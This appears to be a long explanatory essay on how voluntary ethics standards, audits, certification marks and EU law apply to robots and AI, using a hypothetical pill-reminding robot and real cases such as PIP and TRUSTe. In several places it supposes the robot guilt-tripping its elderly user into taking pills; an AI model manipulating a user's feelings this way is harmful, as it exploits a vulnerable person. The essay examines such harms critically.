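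The nextVac specification also explains why it doesn't require more. It says the cleaner doesn't need to answer questions, because it has few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds. The log doesn't need to record the reasons for the cleaner's decisions, because the cleaner has few behaviours, "nor will it learn". Recording these explanations is useful because, if nextVac later added navigation that adapts to each ward, a reader could see that one reason for the simpler log no longer applied.

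### How little is enough

A system complied with the draft if it reached level 1 for just one of the five audiences. Winfield and colleagues observe that practically every robot already comes with a user manual, which is level 1 for users. The maker of almost any robot on sale could therefore have claimed compliance, even if nobody could investigate an accident involving the robot.

They were aware of the problem, and warned that simply saying a system complies with P7001 would be misleading. A proper claim gives the level for each audience, as in the table above. They defended the low minimum by arguing that it might be adequate for some limited and harmless uses, and that makers should choose higher levels based on an ethical risk assessment. This allows one standard to cover both a music recommender and a driverless car, but it leaves the hardest decision, how much transparency is enough,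 to the maker.

It is unclear whether the final standard kept this rule. IEEE's scope statement says that a system must meet set requirements for each level, but gives no minimum across the five audiences. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes each audience's levels as running from "minimally acceptable to stringent". Either way, a buyer would be wise to ask for all five scores.

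### The design process

IEEE 7000 calls for records that let an auditor trace a value from the design to the finished product. An auditor of the pill robot might pick informed consent from its Value Register, ask for the results of the trial with 20 first-time users, and check that the robot on sale stops sending speech to the supplier until its user has agreed to the new terms. A missing test or an unexplained gap in the register would be easy to spot.

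BS 8611 is only a guide, which makes it harder to audit, but following it can help a maker meet a requirement in IEEE 7001. To reach level 2 for lawyers and expert witnesses in the draft of IEEE 7001, a maker must have carried out an ethical risk assessment that it can show them, and BS 8611 is one way to do it. For example, *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, combined the BS 8611 method with an "ethics canvas", a worksheet for discussing a technology's effects on people.

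An auditor can use a team's risk assessment to check whether the team built the fixes it promised. Judging whether the team thought of the right hazards takes much more expertise. An auditor who knew nothing about children could have approved a risk assessment of the toy Purrble that never mentioned bullying.

### IEEE's product mark

CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification programme, awards a mark to a product, service or system. Much of the evidence consists of documents that the client supplies. IEEE describes four stages:

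1. **Enquiry.** An authorised assessor meets the client to identify the product and agree on the scope. They also discuss the client's goals, timeframe and budget.
2. **Ethical profiling.** The two sides agree on which human values the product affects and how strongly. This profile determines the criteria that the product must meet.
3. **Assessment.** The client collects evidence for each criterion. The assessor explains the criteria and gives feedback on the evidence, and the client then submits a "Case for Ethics" arguing that the product conforms.
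4. **Certification.** A separate authorised certifier reviews the case, writes a report, issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry.

IEEE (2021) lists four sets of criteria, covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Under the accountability criteria, a system's capacity to learn is the result of processes that people and organisations designed and remain responsible for, so a firm could not easily excuse the pill robot's guilt-tripping by saying that the robot learned to do this on its own. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) carries a Creative Commons licence, so anyone can read the transparency criteria.

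An assessor's authorisation lasts two years, according to IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition*. IEEE's public accounts of the process mention no expiry date for the product certificate and no return visits by the assessor, which matters a good deal if the product changes every month.

The name CertifAIEd can also cause confusion, because IEEE uses it for a professional qualification that individuals earn by passing an exam. IEEE also licenses an "Assessed by" logo to people who complete a further course. A consultant with a CertifAIEd credential has shown some knowledge of AI ethics, but the credential is not evidence about any product the consultant works on.

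In November 2021 Vienna, the best-known client, became the first city to earn the mark. The certified system sorts incoming customer requests into categories, and IEEE's summary calls the project a proof of concept. It is a fairly easy test for an ethics certificate, since misclassifying a request is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Vienna's certification was also a close collaboration. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, said in 2021 that Vienna had relied on international expertise while developing the software, and had the program certified. IEEE repeats a version of his remark on its current page and identifies the expertise as its own. If that is right, IEEE advised on a system that it also certified. This is understandable in a pilot project, but it makes Vienna weak evidence of how the scheme would work with a reluctant company that had something to hide.

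### The organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor can also focus on how a company runs its AI work rather than on individual products. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control what it does. The company must set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify applying or omitting each one.

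ISO/IEC 42001 is a specification, so a firm can fail an audit against it. But the firm decides how much risk to accept. Suppose the pill robot's maker recorded that mentioning the daughter might distress some users, judged this acceptable because it led more of them to take their pills, and had the right manager sign the decision. An auditor might think this was a poor choice and still find that the management system worked as required.

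The audit usually has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the firm's documents and decides whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe by interviewing staff, picking some projects, and asking to see the risk assessments, approvals and complaints for each.

Auditors cannot read everything, so they rely on samples. Suppose one in twenty of a large firm's project files lacks a proper impact assessment. If an auditor picks ten files at random, the chance of missing every bad one is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. With 50 files, it falls to about 8%. In practice, auditors usually choose files by judgement, and good ones focus on the riskiest projects. But an auditor who finds no problems in the sample may still have missed many in the other files.

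Auditors record a failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and otherwise minor. One engineer's missing training record would probably be minor. A company that had never assessed the impact of any of its robots would have a major nonconformity, and would have to fix it before getting a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to fix it is normally enough.

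Certificates for management systems generally last three years. The certifier does a smaller surveillance audit each year and a fuller recertification audit at the end. The same cycle applies in information security, where firms have much longer experience. A certificate that the Austrian certifier CIS (2024) issued to Siemens in Austria runs from September 2024 to September 2027, subject to annual surveillance audits. CIS confirms the current status only in its online register, so a customer with a copy should still check there.

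Certifiers have to meet standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for those that audit AI management systems, such as what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body can use both documents to decide whether a certifier is competent. This addresses the concern that an experienced factory auditor might know very little about training data.

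A 42001 certificate applies to the organisation, within a stated scope, so the maker of the pill robot could not properly print it on the box as proof that the robot is ethical.

### Evidence after an accident

Audits before release depend on people guessing what might go wrong. After an accident, investigators can examine what did go wrong, but they need good records to do so. IEEE notes, for example, that driverless cars carried only simple event recorders, which showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

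*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft open standard for an ethical black box, the robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. It stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, did and decided, ideally with reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest. Each record carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that helps investigators detect corrupted data.

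The draft requires each robot data record to have the time and a checksum, but the fields for sensor readings, movements, speech and decisions are all optional. A maker could therefore follow the format and record almost nothing of use. Gaps are to be expected in a version 0.1 document that invites comments, but an auditor should still check what a robot's recorder contains before giving credit for having one.

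*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fictional case to show how the evidence would work. An elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. Her care robot is supposed to call for help, but a neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders around the flat.

The investigators extract the last 24 hours of data from the black box and find that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in Rose's home, including at the time of her fall. The camera and other navigation sensors were also producing errors. The robot never registered the fall. It had asked aloud for help with its connection several times, but Rose probably didn't understand what it meant.

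The cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires, and they conclude that this has almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because it also sent its signal through the hub. The team then asks whether each event would still have happened without the one before it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. They recommend adding a backup mobile connection and having the robot report faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

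Product tests might not have revealed the problem with the disinfectant, and the black box log alone would not have explained it. But without the log, the investigators would have had little more than a malfunctioning robot and people's uncertain memories.

Psychological harm is harder to record than a crash. A flight recorder holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold only 30 seconds. These lengths suit crashes because the causes a recorder can register usually come shortly before them. If a robot gradually makes its user feel guilty over three months, a recorder that keeps one day of data will have overwritten most of the evidence. But keeping months of audio from somebody's bedroom would create a serious privacy problem.

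Someone also has to read the log, and Winfield and Studley point out that no agency is responsible for investigating robot accidents in private homes. It is also unclear who should be allowed to use the data. Aviation investigators keep their findings separate from blame and legal claims so that people will speak openly. IEEE 7001, however, includes lawyers among its audiences, and a company that expects its logs to appear in court has a reason to record as little as possible.

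### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

When a system is safety-critical, a government agency often carries out or commissions the certification. With a voluntary standard, the company usually chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality.

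The standard separates the roles of the people involved. Certifiers of management systems must not sell consultancy on such systems, and the person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the audit. An accreditation body supervises the certifier. CertifAIEd also separates assessor from certifier, but its assessors seem to work closely with clients, since they help interpret the criteria and comment on the evidence before the client submits its case. Some help is reasonable when the criteria are new and a small firm has no ethicist, but it becomes a problem if the certifier sees only a file that the assessor helped to improve.

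IEEE tells companies in its marketing brochure that certification will help them "project an image of responsibility" and reduce their liability. These are normal reasons to buy a certificate, but they give a company more reason to want the mark than to want a difficult audit.

Auditors may also lack access to the evidence they need. The client in a CertifAIEd assessment collects the evidence, and is unlikely to volunteer a test that went badly. Even an honest client may not have everything the auditor needs. The pill robot's maker rents its language model from another company, so it may be unable to show anyone the training data or the source code. Firms object, fairly, that unlimited access would expose trade secrets and private data, but a confidentiality agreement can deal with much of this concern, and an auditor can learn a lot by testing the robot without seeing its code. The certificate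 should state how much the auditor saw, so that readers can tell whether the assessor only read documents or spent a week trying to make the robot misbehave.

Böhlen expected IEEE's approach to produce a checklist whose items a firm could satisfy "in a cheap way or a deep way", with nothing to ensure quality. At worst, he thought, it could become a means of ethics whitewashing. He made these remarks before IEEE 7001 was finalized. Its graded levels answer part of his objection, because a firm that stops at a user manual gets a visibly lower score than one that logs the reasons for its robot's decisions. But two firms at the same level may still have done work of different quality. Böhlen thought practical oversight was a good idea in principle, and expected the compliance industry to have its excesses but perhaps become useful, as happened with car safety.

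Winikoff and colleagues suggest a scoresheet that could make shallow compliance easier to see. It covers how reliable a system's explanations are and what steps the developers took to make them reliable. They applied it to six systems, including ChatGPT and a coffee-serving robot, both of which could support a range of explanations. ChatGPT gave its answers immediately, but nothing showed that they were reliable. The robot's developers had to work out explanations by hand from its log, but these were reliable because the log came directly from the software that planned its actions. So far only the scoresheet's inventors have used it, and nobody knows whether other assessors would reach the same answers.

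### When the maker lies

All of these checks work much better if the company is basically honest. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditor. It made breast implants, which European law treated as high-risk medical devices, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that staff had hidden this from the inspectors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

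Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Schmitt argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

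The court ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through business records. But they did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The ruling made some sense for an auditor of quality systems, whose job was to check procedures. However, a company that wants to deceive its auditor will try to hide such evidence.

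The PIP fraud is a worrying precedent for voluntary ethics audits because it happened even though certification was compulsory, the product was a physical object, and a simple chemical test could have exposed it. An auditor of the pill robot has less legal backing and a product that is much harder to test. A dishonest maker could supply a polite robot for the audit and ship a pushier one that looks identical.

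Auditors can borrow some of the remedies, though. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, at which auditors must test a sample of devices or of the production process. Similarly, an auditor could buy a pill robot from a shop without telling the maker, and compare its software and behaviour with the version that passed. The auditor could also compare customer complaints with the company's risk assessment, much as Schmitt wanted someone to compare PIP's invoices with its approved materials. Such checks cost more than reading a file, and a company seeking a voluntary certificate can look for a certifier that doesn't require them.

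## Who can enforce a standard that no one is obliged to adopt?

If the maker of the pill-reminding robot promised to follow an ethical standard and then ignored it, the body that published the standard could do very little. Enforcement has to come from others who have power over the maker. In 2019 Winfield named four candidates: authorities that license technology, customers who care about ethics, professional bodies, and governments as buyers. The laws on contracts, trade marks, advertising and accidents provide four more ways to enforce a standard.

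| Route | Who acts | What triggers action | What the developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A licensing authority | An application, or a breach of the licence conditions | Permission to operate |
| Market advantage | Customers | Discovering that a rival does better, or that a claim was false | Sales and reputation |
| Professional codes | A professional body, or the firm's own engineers | A complaint about a member, or a dispute inside the firm | Staff goodwill (individual members can lose their membership) |
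| Public procurement | A public buyer | A bid that does not meet the tender's conditions | The contract |
| Contract terms | The other party | A breach of the agreed terms | Money, and possibly the whole deal |
| Certification mark | The certifier | A failed audit, or misuse of the mark | The right to display the mark |
| Consumer law | A consumer protection authority | A misleading claim | Fines, and freedom to advertise as it likes |
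| Negligence | An injured person | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Compensation |

### Licences, customers, professions and public buyers

Licensing is the strongest of Winfield's routes to enforcement. An authority that decides who may operate a machine can require licence holders to meet a standard that is otherwise voluntary. Winfield suggested IEEE 7001, on transparency, and IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, as candidates.

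Losing a licence can be very costly. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise could no longer run its cars in the state without a safety driver. The department relied on state regulations, not a voluntary standard, but an authority that can suspend permits could also require a particular kind of data recorder.

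Winfield and Studley note that drone users in the UK have had to register and take a theory test since November 2019. But nobody needs a licence to run a care robot in a flat, so a daughter can switch one on for her mother without registering or taking a test.

Customers can reward a maker for following a standard only if they can tell that it does. A parent comparing two robot teddy bears cannot see which design team worried about deception. BS 8611 doesn't help much, because it does not support claims of compliance. IEEE 7001 is more useful to buyers because they can compare products by its levels of transparency. Even then, the buyer is often not the person at risk. A daughter might choose a robot to help with her mother's pills because it sends the daughter regular reports, but those reports could be the feature her mother most wants to switch off.

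Professional bodies discipline individuals rather than companies. IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery have codes of ethics and can expel members who break them. But most programmers can keep working without belonging to either, so expulsion harms them much less than losing a medical licence would harm a doctor. Winfield expects a less direct effect, in which engineers who take their code seriously press their employers to adopt ethical standards. How well that works probably depends on how easily the employer could replace them.

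Governments have more leverage as buyers. A public hospital could refuse to consider any cleaning robot below level 3 on the IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators, and bidders would then need suitable logs from their own suppliers. Winfield thinks governments can spread standards through an entire supply chain this way without regulating anyone, and suggests the IEEE standards on privacy, bias and employee data as candidates. Since 2014 the UK government has similarly required firms bidding for certain contracts to hold a computer security certificate called Cyber Essentials. A firm that refuses can still sell to everyone else, so purchasing requirements don't affect a toymaker that sells nothing to public bodies.

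### When a standard becomes a promise

A firm that agrees to a standard in a contract gives the other side a right to enforce it. Suppose a care company orders 500 pill robots, and the contract requires the "why did you just do that?" function. If the robots arrive without it, the care company could claim damages and might be entitled to reject them. Its position would be much weaker if the contract only required the maker to follow BS 8611, because that guide leaves so much to the designer.

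The people who live with the robots usually cannot sue under that contract, because they are not parties to it. English law lets outsiders enforce some contracts that are meant to benefit them, but the parties can exclude this right, and businesses often do.

A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, typically after a failed surveillance audit. The firm must then stop using the certification mark, and the mark's owner can sue for trade mark infringement if it doesn't. This threat works only if customers value the mark and the certifier is willing to offend a paying client.

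Consumer authorities can step in when a company's claims are false. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. Breaking a code that a trader says it follows can also count as misleading, but only if the broken commitment is firm and verifiable and the claim is likely to affect what people buy.

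Ethical standards are easier to enforce when an authority can check whether firms follow them. An authority could check a claim that a robot logs the reasons for its decisions, but could hardly check a claim that its maker had thought carefully about people's attachment to it. UK consumer law bans misleading claims, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking that law, without going to court first.

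### TRUSTe's missing checks

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad power to act against deceptive business practices, and in 2014 it used this power against TRUSTe, a certifier that sold privacy seals to websites and apps, including some for children. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year. According to the FTC's complaint, it skipped this recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had recertified clients whose privacy policies still called TRUSTe a non-profit.

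TRUSTe settled the case by agreeing to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks. It also had to give the FTC more information each year about its children's privacy programme and keep records on it for ten years. The FTC made the order final in March 2015.

The FTC acted against TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, because it had told the public that it rechecked websites every year and did not always do so. The FTC did not have to show that any website had mishandled personal data, or decide how often a certifier should recheck them. It could use the same reasoning against a robot maker that advertised yearly ethical audits and then skipped them.

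But the payment came to less than $200 for each missed check, probably less than the checks would have cost, and it came eight years after the first lapses. A firm can also avoid this kind of liability by promising less.

### Standards as evidence in court

Someone who is harmed can sue the maker even if it promised nothing. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the maker took reasonable care. Both sides can use published standards as evidence, so a maker could face questions about BS 8611 without ever having adopted it. Following a respected standard helps a maker but does not guarantee that it will win. A maker that ignored one is not automatically liable, but it may have to explain why it skipped a precaution that a committee of experts recommended.

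A firm also cannot defend itself by showing that the rest of its industry was equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working radios, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. The appeal court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

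Negligence law works better for physical injuries than for most ethical harms. English courts generally do not award damages in negligence for distress alone unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. The pill robot's user could sue for her injuries if careless design made it knock her over, but she would probably have no claim if it made her feel guilty every morning for a year.

### How EU law takes up a standard

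Legislators can also give a standard legal effect. The EU has done this since 1985 by writing laws that set out essential requirements and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission explained the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard that supports a particular law.
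2. A committee of experts drafts it. Commission officials can attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not vote or do any of the drafting.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard produced in this way is called a harmonised standard. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, products that meet it have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that they also meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

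Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the cited standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. A maker may ignore those standards, but it then has to build its own case that the system complies. An authority can still act if it finds that a system breaks the law despite meeting the standards. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties go up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

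Using a harmonised standard can also spare a maker an outside inspection, which is a strong reason to adopt a supposedly optional standard. The makers of some products can assess their own work if they apply harmonised standards. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when such a product is also a high-risk AI system, its maker keeps this option only if it applies standards or official substitutes that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

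Neither BS 8611 nor the IEEE 7000 series gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because none of the three recognised European standards bodies produced them at the Commission's request. A maker could reach the highest transparency level for users in IEEE 7001 and still have to show separately that it met the Act's transparency rules.

Many home robots are not high-risk under the Act. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, policing and emotion recognition. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU law requires an outside body to assess. A robot that only reminds its user to take her pills probably fits neither description, unless it counts as a medical device. Ari, the humanoid robot that offered a video call when its user looked lonely, is more likely to be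 high-risk, because reading loneliness from someone's face is a form of emotion recognition.

### Late standards, later law

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, and to products a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
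|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards helped delay binding law by a year or more. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cite the late arrival of other guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the recitals, keeping the law's original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. Makers had no legal duty to use the missing standards, but the delay suggests that legislators expected most companies to depend on them.

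The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems used only for things like convenience or user assistance no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The pill robot could be hard to classify, because a reminder sounds like user assistance but a missed heart pill can put someone in hospital.

The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable machinery standards on AI exist, makers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

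### One standard out of a whole set

By autumn 2026 one of the AI Act standards, EN 18286, had completed the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. CEN-CENELEC wrote "This standard changes everything" in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

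That is quite a claim for a standard on quality management. EN 18286 covers the procedures a company needs for governing, documenting and maintaining its high-risk systems, which Article 17 of the Act requires. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation more than the robot. The rules for the system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and these are the ones that the European Commission mentions when it explains the presumption in its request for the standards. Most of the standards meant to support them were still drafts in July 2026, according to a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026):

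| Subject | Document | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

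The same committee also works on ethics, and in 2026 it published EN 18274, which sets out the competences a professional AI ethicist needs. Its project most similar to BS 8611 is a planned set of guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues, but these will be a technical specification, which has less authority than a full European standard. The EU therefore seems likely to give legal effect to standards on logs and data sets well before it does so to anything resembling an ethical risk assessment.

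In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. Normally, their national members comment and vote on a draft during the Enquiry, then hold a Formal Vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a new arrangement in which the committee can skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry goes well and deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a consumer group that finds a serious flaw during the Enquiry may not see it fixed until companies are already using the standard.

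A year later the Commission proposed wider reforms. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a substitute for standards that are not ready. It would also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, which might eventually include documents like IEEE's. Four years is still a long time in AI, since a robot's supplier might replace its language model several times in one year.

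### Codes of conduct for everything else

Under Article 95 of the AI Act, national governments and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, are supposed to promote voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. Companies that sign up would apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to these systems. A code can also cover matters such as environmental sustainability, inclusive design and effects on vulnerable people. Industry associations and individual companies can both write codes.

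The maker of the pill robot could use such a code to commit to an ethical risk assessment. The Act sets no penalty for breaking a code or never joining one. The only change the Omnibus made to this arrangement is that officials should consider the needs of slightly larger companies as well as small ones.

A voluntary code of conduct has some legal force if the maker advertises it, because consumer law can then hold the maker to its firm and verifiable commitments. This gives makers an incentive to keep their commitments vague.

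### Private committees and public values

Critics object that this system lets private committees decide questions that belong to elected politicians. Some of what a standard settles is technical, such as the format of a time stamp, but a standard on bias also involves judgments about fairness. If a larger share of one sex were qualified for a job, a hiring tool that picked exactly the qualified applicants would select men and women at different rates, and an engineer cannot measure whether that is unfair.

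Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman, complaining that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up committee minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests in the committees.

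The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone beneath a Dublin youth centre, the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned two non-profit groups' request to the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The court found an overriding public interest in letting people see them.

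Readers still normally have to pay a standards body for a copy. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, the nine documents in the table above (counting the three parts of prEN 18229 separately) would cost about €1,350. That would matter little to an AI company, but it might matter to a small charity that wanted to check the documents for problems. Standards bodies say that sales help fund the drafting. But other funding models seem possible, because IEEE has offered several of its 7000-series standards for free since 2023.

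The Commission's main defence is that it keeps control of the result. It can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object after the Commission cites one. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC also have to report every six months on how they include smaller firms and civil society. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

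These checks should catch a standard that falls short of the law. They are much less useful when the law leaves a question open and the committee answers it in industry's favour, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It therefore matters a lot who sits on the committee. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether a committee is balanced.

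No company has to use a harmonised standard, as defenders can also point out, but a small firm without specialist lawyers is unlikely to turn down the easiest way to satisfy a regulator. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the critics at least on openness. She asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though she cannot force it to comply.

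### Robots in private homes

In a UK care home, the pill robot would arguably come under the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work. According to Winfield and Studley in 2023, it had no regulator or accident investigator in a private home.

General safety laws for machinery and consumer goods already covered robots that people buy for their homes, and EU law has since gone further:

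- Since December 2024, makers of consumer products have had to report accidents in which their products cause death or serious harm to someone's health or safety.
- Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.
- From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation is due to require makers to deal with psychological stress from interacting with a machine.
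- From August 2030, a new toy safety regulation will cover children's mental health, which would matter for a product like RoboTed.

These laws mostly regulate what a maker may sell, and they do not give anyone the job of checking how a robot treats its user at home. The authorities therefore depend on reports from makers and complaints from users. If the pill robot's nagging has gradually made its user feel guilty, she may not realise that she has anything to complain about.

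The gap in accident investigation has narrowed less. In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can investigate injuries in the home, though its remit covers thousands of kinds of product. The EU's reporting duty relies on makers to report accidents that their own products cause. In the fictional case of Rose, the robot did not cause her fall but failed to call for help afterwards, so its maker could argue that it had nothing to report. Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have a specialist body that would go to Rose's flat, read the robot's black box and publish its findings, as air accident investigators do after a crash.

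## Do companies keep to voluntary standards in practice?

It is hard to find out how many companies follow BS 8611 or the IEEE 7000 series, or how well they do so. Companies can buy these standards without disclosing whether they use them, and the first edition of BS 8611 said that readers should not claim compliance with it. Certificates are easier to count, but only some schemes issue them.

The reported projects that used these standards are encouraging but probably not typical. Vienna, UNICEF and the developers of the PfleKoRo care robot all volunteered, and some of the people who described the results had helped to write the standard. Their reports do not compare companies that adopted a standard with similar companies that did not, so they provide little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

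Researchers have made such comparisons for voluntary schemes in other industries. Their results are mostly discouraging, especially for schemes that let companies check themselves.

### Who signs up

In October 1989 the main trade association of the US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care. The industry needed a better reputation. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

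Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could respond by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. No outside party had to verify their reports, and the association did not expel any member for falling short.

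*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

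Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. This makes sense if membership works partly as insurance. A company with a bad record has more to fear from campaigners and courts, and as a member it can point to the same codes as its cleaner rivals. Economists call this adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want. A more innocent explanation is that dirtier companies have the most to learn from such a programme. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

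Something similar seems to have happened with TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that the FTC later pursued for skipping its yearly checks. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) assessed about half a million popular websites using the company SiteAdvisor's automated tests for spam, spyware, scams and other nuisances. He also examined BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal.

| Websites | Passed the tests | Failed | Share that failed |
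|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should make visitors more confident only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. But sites that failed the tests were more likely to have TRUSTe's seal than sites that passed (about 38 in every 10,000, compared with about 17). The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

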